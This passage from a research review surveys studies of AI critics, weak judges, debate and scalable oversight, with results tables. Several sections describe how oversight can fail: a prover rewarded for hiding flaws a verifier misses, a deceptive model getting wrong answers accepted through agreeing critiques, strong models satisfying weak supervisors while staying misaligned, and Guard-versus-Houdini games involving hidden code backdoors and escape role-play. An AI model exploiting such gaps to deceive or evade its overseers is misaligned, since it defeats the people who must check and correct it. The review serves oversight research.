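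That comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is. DeepSeek-GRM scored 58.1% on the same test without any training for it. On the simpler question of whether a change helps, its accuracy was 58.4% and its F1 was 73.6%. A judge that always answered "yes" would get almost exactly those scores if 58% of the changes helped. The trained critic may therefore be only about five points better than always answering "yes".

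When the smaller critic chose which ideas an agent should test, the agent's average score across 11 fields of machine learning rose from 38.8 to 41.5. The score was 39.2 when the same model without critic training chose the ideas, and 39.9 when Gemini did. The team also used a critic to train the model that proposes ideas. The critic's confident predictions served as rewards, and the team ran real experiments for the uncertain cases. This allowed 2.75 times as many training updates for the same amount of experimental work.

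When reinforcement learning rewarded only the verdict, a critic that could reason in any format began to write shorter analyses and use superficial shortcuts, and its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 40.3%. A critic that had to compare the old and new versions on every criterion improved from 55.6% to 60.7%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the required comparisons kept training stable.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Tsinghua University, presents a system that improves an agent's "harness", the prompts, tools and memory around a language model, without changing the model. Fixed criteria become less useful as the agent stops making the mistakes they describe, so the system collects new failures in each round and writes criteria to match.

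A judge then checks the agent's behaviour against each criterion without knowing whether the agent succeeded. The system prioritises criteria that separate successes from failures and uses the top ten to guide changes to the harness. It accepts a change only if the agent does better on a separate set of tasks. On unseen tasks, this raised one agent's average score from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best rival method.

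*Reward Engine* (2026) describes almost the opposite policy. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use, checks each repair against all the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward while it is in use. Freezing makes the reward easier to inspect, though evolving criteria can keep up with new failures. *Reward Engine* also repeats a warning that the gains researchers credit to critiques can sometimes be explained by asking the model to try again.

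### A third purpose

These systems suggest that AI judges and critics have a third purpose, improving the model itself, besides cheap evaluation and oversight. People who run benchmarks want to know how good a model is. DeepSeek wanted a better prover, and would presumably have accepted a verifier whose scores were useless for ranking models, as long as the proofs improved. An overseer wants to know whether to trust a piece of work, but in most of these training runs nobody reads the critiques.

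Oversight and training also call for different evaluators. Meta's critic was wrong about more than a third of proposed changes, which would make it a poor overseer, but it was a worthwhile source of rewards because Meta used real experiments for the uncertain cases. Training doesn't require an evaluator to give reasons, either. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trains a verifier without step-by-step rationales, has it compare answers with references, and rewards the model according to the verifier's confidence. By contrast, OpenAI used a scalar reward model to train CriticGPT, whose critiques were the intended output.

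The same model can be used for both evaluation and training. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists Auto-J alongside DeepSeek-GRM as a source of "critique rewards", although GAIR had tested Auto-J mainly as an evaluator.

One reply is that oversight is meant to provide a reliable training signal. The 2016 and 2022 accounts of scalable oversight both include supplying good rewards. Meta's critic, which combines frequent, lightweight predictions with a few resource-intensive experiments, closely matches the arrangement that Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016.

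Some developers also link their work to oversight. Liu and colleagues write in their ethics statement that methods like theirs could help scale human oversight. Zhang and colleagues used model-written rationales partly because human ones become harder to get as models surpass human reasoning. The DeepSeekMath-V2 team wants its verifier to stay ahead of a prover that keeps improving, a goal close to the central aim of scalable oversight.

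The reply is right about what oversight needs, but it depends on the word "reliable". The formula rewards the prover for admitting a flaw if the verifier can find it too, and otherwise penalizes the admission. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the prover detects but the verifier misses, so the verifier gives the proof 1. The prover earns 1.00 if it claims the proof is perfect. If it honestly gives the proof 0, it earns only 0.76, because its score is as far as possible from the verifier's and R_Z is therefore 0.

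The automatic labels have the same weakness. If none of the analyses finds a flaw, the proof is labeled correct in the verifier's training data, and the verifier learns to accept similar proofs.

This may not matter much to someone who wants a better prover, since most proofs that survive 64 checks are probably right and human markers confirmed that the contest results were good. But the most important flaws for an overseer are those that the prover has detected and the verifier misses. A team that trains only for higher scores will usually notice reward errors that lower test scores, but it has little reason to look for errors that leave the scores unchanged or raise them.

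## Chinese critic research that sets out to supervise stronger models

Three 2025 papers from Chinese teams present critics as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The critics are meant to catch mistakes that a supervisor would miss. One paper tests its idea on people, and the other two describe mathematics critics trained on problems with known answers.

### Critiques of critiques

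If a proof is too hard for people to check, they might still be able to check a critique of it. If that is also too hard, they could check a critique of the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, tested whether this works in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*.

They started with two hypotheses. The first is that criticising a critique can be easier than writing it. The second is that the same holds at each further level, so that a critique of a critique of a critique is easier still. They reason that checking work is usually easier than producing it, and that this applies to critiques too. A critique of a long proof has also already picked out the steps that matter. They compare this to a manager who evaluates subordinates' assessments without going through all the details.

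This is convincing for the complaints a critique makes, but less so for the ones it leaves out. The false critique of the median function, "Fails on negative numbers", takes one line of code to refute. But if the critique says the function is fine, the only way to show it's wrong is to find the bug, which was the original task. In MetaCritique's terms, a second critic can easily check precision, but checking recall takes about as much work as before.

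The team's protocol gets around this to some extent by using two of everything, since one critique may mention what the other missed.

1. Two people, or two runs of a model, answer a multiple-choice question and explain their reasoning.
2. A critic reads both answers, says what is right or wrong with them, and gives its own answer to the question.
3. A second-level critic reads the question, both answers and two such critiques, and again gives its own answer.
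4. A third-level critic reads all of that and two second-level critiques, and does the same.

In general,

Cⁿ(Q, R₁, R₂, …, C₁ⁿ⁻¹, C₂ⁿ⁻¹) → (Tⁿ, Aⁿ),

where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the answers, T is the critic's written reasoning and A is its choice. Everyone in the chain answers the same question, so their accuracy is easy to compare.

One of the paper's examples is a reading question about traditional crafts that asks which option doesn't reflect the value of passing them on. One person chose farm tools, and the other chose medical pottery because the passage only mentions pots for eating and daily life. Two critics supported the second answer. The second-level critic agreed with them but thought one had given a weak reason for rejecting the farm tools.

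### Second-level critiques against a simple vote

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators. They used 64 questions from each of five tests, including China's university entrance exam (the gaokao) and an English exam for Chinese university students.

A second-level critique depends on five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final critique). A fair comparison therefore uses five pieces of work combined in a simpler way. The team tried a majority vote among five independent answers and a vote among three critiques of the same two answers.

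| Test | One answer | One critique | Second-level critique | Vote of five answers | Vote of three critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |
| Gaokao mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 84.9% |

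The most striking result is the rise in mathematics from 66.3% to 82.5% to 90.6%. But a vote of five answers reaches 81.8%, so using more people could alone account for nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

Second-level critiques beat the vote of three critiques by less than one question on the English and civil service tests, and tied with it on the Chinese test (one question is worth 1.6 percentage points). They led by 1.7 questions on the figure puzzles and 2.6 in mathematics. Second-level critiques never did worse than either vote, which favours the hypothesis, but the evidence is thin outside mathematics.

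Wen and colleagues also compared second-level critics with a rule that tallies all the earlier verdicts. The critics won by 3 to 9 points, and the team concluded that the critics were adding new insights. But the rule is easy to beat. On all five tests, it did worse than accepting a single first-level critique, because it gives the original answers as much weight as the critiques of them.

The team tried third-level critiques on two of the tests. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 63.3% and 91.2% for the best vote that used the same amount of work. Those leads amount to about two and a half questions in English and one and a half in mathematics.

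Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the task got easier, since each critic sees more than the one before. The time each task took is more direct evidence. In Chinese, people took an average of 17.8 minutes to answer a question, 13.9 to write a critique and 10.3 to write a second-level critique, a drop that would save time for whoever makes the final decision. In mathematics, where accuracy rose most, the times did not fall (14.6, 14.6 and 15.5 minutes).

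### People judging a stronger model

The experiments more relevant to oversight used two tests on which AI models outperformed the participants: the hardest multiple-choice questions in gaokao mathematics, and questions from an exam for university English majors. Two of Alibaba's open models, the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, wrote the answers and then criticised them. People judged the results at each level.

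| Accuracy | Answer | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, people with the 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 7B model alone | 46.1% | 47.7% | 50.8% | |
| Mathematics, people with the 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Mathematics, 72B model alone | 63.3% | 61.7% | 64.1% | |
| English, people with the 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
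| English, 7B model alone | 52.3% | 61.7% | 64.8% | |
| English, people with the 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| English, 72B model alone | 65.6% | 65.6% | 68.0% | |

In the "Answer" column, people worked without any help. Everywhere else, they had the model's work from the previous levels.

Wen and colleagues emphasise that people were usually more accurate than the output they were judging. This was true in 10 of 12 comparisons. The largest gap was 8.6 points, in mathematics, where the 7B model's critiques were right 47.7% of the time and people who judged those critiques were right 56.3% of the time. This is encouraging, because without help people had done worse than the model in all four settings.

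Very little of the improvement came from the recursion, though. Seeing two of the model's answers raised people's accuracy by an average of 23 points. Adding the model's critiques of those answers raised it by another 2.3 points. Adding another level lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and third-level critiques made people less accurate in three of the four settings.

Comparing people with the model also tests whether the person is needed. When both judged the same level, people were 5 to 7 points more accurate in mathematics, but neither was consistently better in English. The mathematics result is some evidence of useful oversight, but Recchia and colleagues' objection to Bowman's sandwiching trial applies here too, because the people and the model may have known different things.

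The experiment was easier than real oversight. Wen and colleagues wanted the model's outputs to vary, so they removed questions that it always got right or always got wrong. That's reasonable for testing the protocol, but it leaves out cases in which the model makes the same mistake every time, which are the hardest for a supervisor to catch.

The model also wasn't deceptive. A deceptive model could get a wrong answer accepted by writing two answers that agree and two critiques that praise them. Debate is meant to prevent this by giving the two sides opposite goals, so that one of them gains by exposing a false claim. Wen and colleagues see it as an advantage that their judges can reject both sides or accept a consensus. The drawback is that nobody in the chain has an incentive to reveal a mistake that everyone else shares.

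### Models gain little from extra levels

When models took every role, critiques at any level usually failed to improve on the first answers. The team looked more closely at hard questions, which a model answered correctly sometimes but less than 70% of the time. On competition mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 34.6% with one critique, then to 35.2% and 35.9% with further levels. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Google's Gemma 2 improved from 24.7% to 40.0%, but a second level lowered that to 34.7%.

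Even these gains may be somewhat inflated, because the team picked questions on which the first answers were poor. A model that has done unusually badly on a question tends to do better the next time anyway.

A breakdown by the answers the critics were given helps explain the result. When one answer was right and the other wrong, Qwen reached the right answer 55.5% of the time, barely better than picking one at random. When both were right, it gave the right answer 98.4% of the time, and when both were wrong, 1.1%. A second level of critique didn't help much: accuracy was 55.7% on mixed pairs and 1.6% when both answers were wrong.

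A critic that almost never rejects both answers when both are wrong is of little use as an overseer, however many levels are added above it. Wen and colleagues conclude that models need specific training in critique, and cite CriticGPT as an example.

### Critiques written with a solution in view

In *Enabling Scalable Oversight via Self-Evolving Critic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), who also built the RealCritic benchmark, tried to provide that training with a method called SCRIT. They wanted to know how the most capable model available could become a better critic without a stronger model to teach it.

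The team started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. When asked to check a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, the model often approved every step without really examining it, which the team calls rubber-stamping. It did better with a correct solution to compare against, so the team used correct solutions to produce training data.

1. Seven models solve a large set of problems. The team keeps the problems that have at least one right solution and one wrong one, which leaves 665,000 pairs of a problem and a solution.
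2. Qwen gets a solution to check and a different, correct solution to the same problem. It notes the key ideas in the correct one, goes through the other step by step until it finds an error, and writes a correction.
3. Qwen then checks the correction without seeing the correct solution. If it finds a mistake, the team discards the critique. About 51% of critiques pass.
4. Qwen trains on 170,000 examples from which the team has removed the correct solution and the notes about it. It learns to write without help the kind of critique that it could previously write only with help.

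CritiqueLLM's developers had done something similar with GPT-4, but here Qwen writes its own training data.

After training, Qwen corrected 50.0% of wrong solutions on RealCritic, up from 39.7%. A model could achieve that just by judging more solutions wrong, but Qwen's score also rose from 57.7% to 62.1% on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, where needless changes to right solutions would have lowered the score. On its own solutions, Qwen improved only from 61.7% to 62.9%. This smallest gain is probably the most relevant, because here the critic is no stronger than the model it's checking.

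In another test, the critic had to locate the first wrong step to within one step and fix the solution. Its F1 score, which here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, rose from 37.8% to 45.0%.

### Bugs planted by a model

Tang and colleagues compared SCRIT with a version of the tampering that OpenAI used for CriticGPT. In this version, Qwen planted errors in correct solutions, then trained on critiques of the results. Its average score across the three RealCritic settings fell from 53.0% before training to 49.0%, while SCRIT raised it to 58.3%. Training on plain critiques, written without a correct solution or a planted error, raised it to about 55.1%.

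The planted errors were too simple and repetitive. Most were arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables, whereas real mistakes are subtler and more varied. So the result is evidence against having a model plant bugs without much quality control, but it is little evidence about tampering by skilled people, which OpenAI used.

Self-validation in step 3 helped but was not essential. With 10,000 training examples, leaving it out lowered the F1 score from 40.2% to 37.2% and the average RealCritic score from 56.8% to 56.0%.

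### Scalable oversight with an answer key

SCRIT needs correct solutions to show the critic. This seems to conflict with its stated purpose, because nobody has a correct solution for many of the tasks Bowman and colleagues had in mind.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless place the method within scalable oversight. The best argument for this is that the critic needs an answer key only during training. As with OpenAI's prover-verifier games and Kimi K2's critic, the hope is that the skill carries over to problems nobody can mark.

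After training only on mathematics, the critic improved from 52.8% to 61.4% on science questions, which is some evidence of transfer between subjects. But those questions also have known answers, and the transfer that matters for oversight is from easier problems to harder ones.

The training data gives reason to doubt that kind of transfer. About 92% of critiques of grade-school problems passed self-validation, compared with 27.1% for olympiad problems. When the seven models gave seven different answers to a problem, only 15.5% of critiques passed. The method therefore produces the fewest usable examples for the hardest problems, where a supervisor most needs help. In a smaller experiment, a model trained on problems with less disagreement among the seven models was also better at finding errors than one trained on problems with more disagreement (F1 of 42.3% against 38.1%).

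The answer key isn't fully reliable either. The original dataset's solutions weren't guaranteed to be right, so the team had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a specialist mathematics model that could use tools, solve the problems again. They kept the answers that a separate reward model scored highly. When people checked 100 of these answers, about 85% were correct.

The paper's claim that the method works without external supervision is too strong. Although no person or stronger model wrote the critiques, a specialist model and a reward model determined which answers counted as correct, and therefore which solutions the critic learned to treat as flawed.

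The first version of the paper, from January 2025, had "scalable oversight" in its title. By August, the team had dropped the phrase, and the new conclusion described improvements "in domains with verifiable solutions", which is closer to what they tested. The experiments show that a model can become a better critic of mathematics without a stronger critic to copy. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the model can supervise anything more capable than itself.

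### DeepCritic's second look at each step

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to train a smaller, 7-billion-parameter critic at Renmin University in Beijing. They noticed that existing critics tend to repeat the reasoning of the step they're checking and then approve it, so they built a critique of the critique into their critic's reasoning.

The training examples came from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people labelled each step of mathematics solutions as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B wrote a critique of each step, then a second one that either checked the step differently or criticised the first critique. It then merged the two into one long critique. The team kept about 4,500 solutions for which the second verdicts matched the human labels on every step.

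In this data, the second critique reversed a wrong first verdict on 1,303 of about 27,800 steps. These reversals aren't good evidence for Wen's first hypothesis, because the team sampled 16 second critiques for each step and picked one that agreed with the human label.

After learning from these examples, the critic was trained further with reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 1 for correctly identifying the first wrong step, or the absence of one, and 0 otherwise. One version used 40,700 solutions with human labels, and another used 14,200 with automatic labels, for cases where human labels are too expensive or impossible to get.

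To label where a wrong solution went wrong automatically, the team cut it off after each step and had a model finish it several times. For example, if more than half of the attempts succeed when the model continues from step 1, 2 or 3, but none succeed from step 4 or any later step, the error is probably in step 4. People don't have to read the steps, but the team still needs to know the correct final answer to tell which attempts succeeded.

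| Critic | Average F1 on six test sets |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 34.1 |
| DeepCritic after imitating the long critiques | 54.1 |
| DeepCritic with automatic labels | 63.5 |
| DeepCritic with human labels | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote the long critiques | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 |

The finished critic beat its teacher by 12.5 points, which was possible because its reward depended on labels that, unlike JudgeLM's, didn't come from the teacher. The last row makes this a little less impressive, because DeepSeek's model of the same size did about as well as the version of DeepCritic with automatic labels. DeepSeek's model had learned to reason at length but had no special training as a critic.

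### A 7-billion-parameter critic for a 72-billion-parameter model

Yang and colleagues also used DeepCritic to help Qwen2.5-72B revise its answers. On 500 competition problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 82.0%. On 60 harder problems from the AIME, an American contest, its correct answers rose from 7 to 9. Feedback from the 7-billion-parameter model without critic training lowered accuracy on the 500 problems to 76.2%. The team describes these results as a sign that weak models could supervise strong ones.

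The critic is a tenth of the size of the model it helped, but the gap in ability was small. In the same experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen solved 74.0% of the 500 problems by itself, three percentage points below the larger model. DeepCritic was also much better than the larger model at finding errors, the task it was used for. The experiment shows that a small specialist can help a large generalist, but not that a critic can help a model whose work is too difficult for it.

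A critic can also help by solving the problem itself. Yang and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek's model often continued past the first error and gave the right answer, even though they had told it to stop, so they reported its results separately. But DeepCritic can also give the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a solution gives 3 as the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5, and DeepCritic's critique corrects it: "the correct remainder is 1, not 3." Some of the larger model's improvement may therefore have come from reading the answer.

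*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a code critic by rewarding it for how much its feedback helped another model correct its programs. The critic was trained with one fixed model but also helped stronger ones. Repeated rounds of critique and revision improved results by up to 106.1% in relative terms. The reward suits users who want working code, but it also gives the critic an incentive to put the corrected program in its feedback, which makes the result harder to interpret as oversight.

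### A test with a larger gap

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) comes closer to testing a critic that is weaker than the model it criticises. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) were all at Rutgers University in the United States, so the work isn't Chinese, but some of the models are Alibaba's. In one experiment, the critic was Qwen3-1.7B, which solved 40.0% of 60 AIME problems by itself. The model it criticised, Qwen3-8B, solved 71.7%.

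Other researchers, including some at GAIR, have trained strong models on answers from weaker ones. Jin and colleagues think it is more realistic to ask a weak model for criticism, because the model doesn't need to know the answer to give it. Someone who can't write a median function might still ask, "Have you tried a list of even length?" As long as the suggestion isn't misleading, the stronger model can work out the rest.

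With the weak critic's help, Qwen3-8B solved two more of the 60 problems, raising its score to 75.0%. In another pair, a small version of Microsoft's Phi-4 criticised the full-sized model. The full-sized model's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

The IFEval gain is large, but much of it may have come from having a second try. The strong model wrote a new answer after each critique, and the team didn't compare this with revising without a critique. They did test deliberately bad critiques, reusing ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one where they could find any. They gave the model 16 attempts at each question and counted the question as solved if any attempt succeeded.

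| Solved within 16 attempts | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| With bad critiques | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| With ordinary critiques | 90.4% | 90.8% |

On IFEval, bad critiques produced most of the improvement that ordinary ones did, so the content of the critiques can't have mattered much. On GPQA Diamond, bad critiques produced no improvement, which is better evidence that the weak critic contributed something. But making full use of these gains requires being able to tell which of 16 answers is right.

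### Training on a weak model's critiques

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to improve without the critic, using a method called on-policy critique distillation (OPCD). The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. The team keeps the critique if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. The strong model then learns to predict each word of its original answer as it would if it could see the critique. In symbols, training reduces

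KL(π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎))

at each position t, where x is the question, y₍<t₎ is the answer so far and f is the critique. KL is a measure of how much the model's predictions without the critique differ from its predictions with it. After each round, the strong model writes new answers and the weak model criticises those, so the critiques keep up with the strong model's current mistakes.

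On IFEval, the full-sized Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. The science result is less convincing. Qwen3-4B, with Qwen3-1.7B as its critic, improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 questions kept out of training. But 42.7% was its best score in ten rounds of training, and by the last round it had fallen to 39.3%. The team chose the best round using the same 121 questions, so some of the 4.5-point gain is probably luck.

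OPCD has the same limitation as SCRIT. Jin and colleagues motivate the method with cases in which a weak supervisor can't judge the final answer, but their filter depends on knowing whether the revised answer is correct. Whoever runs the training therefore needs the correct answers, even though the weak critic doesn't.

This would be a serious problem if a strong model behaved differently on questions its supervisors couldn't check. Jin and colleagues note that earlier research led by Wenkai Yang, DeepCritic's first author, found similar behavior, in which strong models could satisfy a weak supervisor on questions it understood while remaining misaligned on those it didn't. A filter that keeps only questions with known answers would exclude the second kind.

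## What happens when the evaluator is weaker than what it judges

Like the sandwiching trials, most tests of weak evaluators use questions whose answers the researchers know but withhold from the judge. To save money, researchers often use a weak language model as the judge instead of a person.

In consultancy, the simplest arrangement, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Suppose the question is whether the median function from earlier is correct. A consultant arguing that it is can show that it gives the right answer for `[3, 1, 2]`. In a debate, the opponent can bring up `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and the judge can settle the matter by working through that example. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, hoping that telling the truth would be the best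 strategy for both sides, even when the judge is much less capable than they are.

### Debate when nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested both arrangements on nine sets of two-choice questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. These models are long out of date, but the choice of comparisons is still instructive.

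Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. Consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would do no better than chance. A harder test is whether judges do better with debate than without any help. All but the weakest judge did on reading questions where only the debaters could see the article. Judges who read the article themselves did better still.

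On questions about subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, most of the benefit disappeared.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The gains on the reading questions may therefore have come mostly from debaters giving the judge facts it didn't have. That's useful, but a model that reasons better than its supervisor poses a different problem, and the table is closer to that one.

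Kenton and colleagues also looked at "open" versions of consultancy and debate, in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini chose correctly 84% of the time. In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. A judge who always agreed with such a consultant would score 84% and never catch a mistake, so high accuracy is poor evidence that any oversight is taking place. In open debate, judges noticed wrong choices far more often, but they also rejected a few more right ones.

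More rounds of argument didn't help, and stronger debaters made judges only slightly more accurate. The team prompted the models to argue but didn't train them to win. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side easier to beat.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the gap. The team, at MIT, treats oversight as a game between a Guard and a "Houdini", a usually stronger model that tries to get past it. They had many models play each other in both roles, then rated each model in each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

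p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. Against a Houdini rated 400 points higher, it wins about 9% of the time.

The first of the four games was the party game Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a secret killer, and the second was a debate before a judge. In the third, the Houdini hid a backdoor in a program and the Guard looked for it. The fourth was a role-play in which an AI tried to escape from the company developing it.

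Engels and colleagues compared the models' ratings in each game with their general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena. In the debate and the escape game, more capable models made better Guards but hardly any better Houdinis. The backdoor game was more worrying, because extra ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard. The more capable models were more likely to write backdoors that worked, but they were no better at disguising them.

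A large capability gap might be easier to oversee in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Suppose that a Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, and that game ratings rise point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard.

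| Stages | Guard's advantage at each stage | Chance of winning each stage | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 300 | 85% | 27% |

Four stages are much better than one, but eight are worse than four because there are more chances to fail. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single stage is best.

Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in their own games when the final model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. With the best number of stages, the Guards would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape game. The rate is 51.7% in Debate, where a judge would be right half the time by guessing.

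The team played only single stages and calculated these figures from the results, assuming that the trends continue in a straight line. In the backdoor games they ran, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% figure presumably depends on extending the trend to stronger models. None of the four figures should be treated as a forecast, but they show how quickly moderate failure rates add up.

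### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to the case where the judge can see everything. A strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model then judges whether the answer is right. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same procedure without the critic.

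The team used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones. If 65% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything has 65% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 39%.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone (strong model, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge did its own checking (without critic, with critic) |
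|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last column covers a reviewed set of correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which the team considers the safer estimate. The changes in the last two rows aren't statistically significant.

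Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tests the critic's claims instead of repeating them. The last two pairs met neither condition. Because both conditions failed together, and there were only five pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

Where the critic helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In training, approving a wrong answer is a more important error than rejecting a correct one, because it reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward.

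Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from a single critique. This fits the recursive critique experiments, where extra levels of critique added little to people's accuracy.

In the successful pairs, however, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own, so an overseer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdict without the judge. The main reason to keep a weak judge is that the strong model might not be trustworthy. But these critics were free to give their own verdicts, and the team didn't test what happens when a critic tries to mislead the judge.

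### What AI help does for people

In an experiment in their confirmation-bias study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 human judges four two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The judges answered, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then answered again. The team chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of each judge's four.

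People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time. Offering them the chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by an average of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong, so they weren't simply credulous. They also ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model supported the right answer in the conversation, although it had got the question wrong when the team tested it beforehand. In 40 of the 72, people noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from several of them, which is what oversight is supposed to involve.

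But they also rejected correct answers. The overall accuracy implies that they went wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had got right, which more than cancelled out the 72 they corrected.

This gets harder as models improve. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and people fix mistakes and spoil right answers at the same rates as before. They would fix about 19 of its 50 mistakes but spoil more than 160 of its right answers. People would presumably trust a better model more and spoil fewer right answers, but they would probably fix fewer mistakes too. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which teams of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

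Critiques helped OpenAI's contractors find more flaws, but didn't clearly help them choose the better of two answers. A critic that helps people find flaws can still fail to help them choose, because a plausible complaint about a good answer may lead them to reject it. A trial of critics that assist people should therefore count both the flaws people find with the critic's help and the correct answers they reject because of it. It should also compare the final result with what people would have got by accepting the model's answer.

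### Judging work that has no answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a question without a known answer. The work was part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. To estimate how well people judge proposals, they compared those preferences with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, and found 77% agreement.

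The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none of them was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has an error of about ten points, so the order of the models means little.

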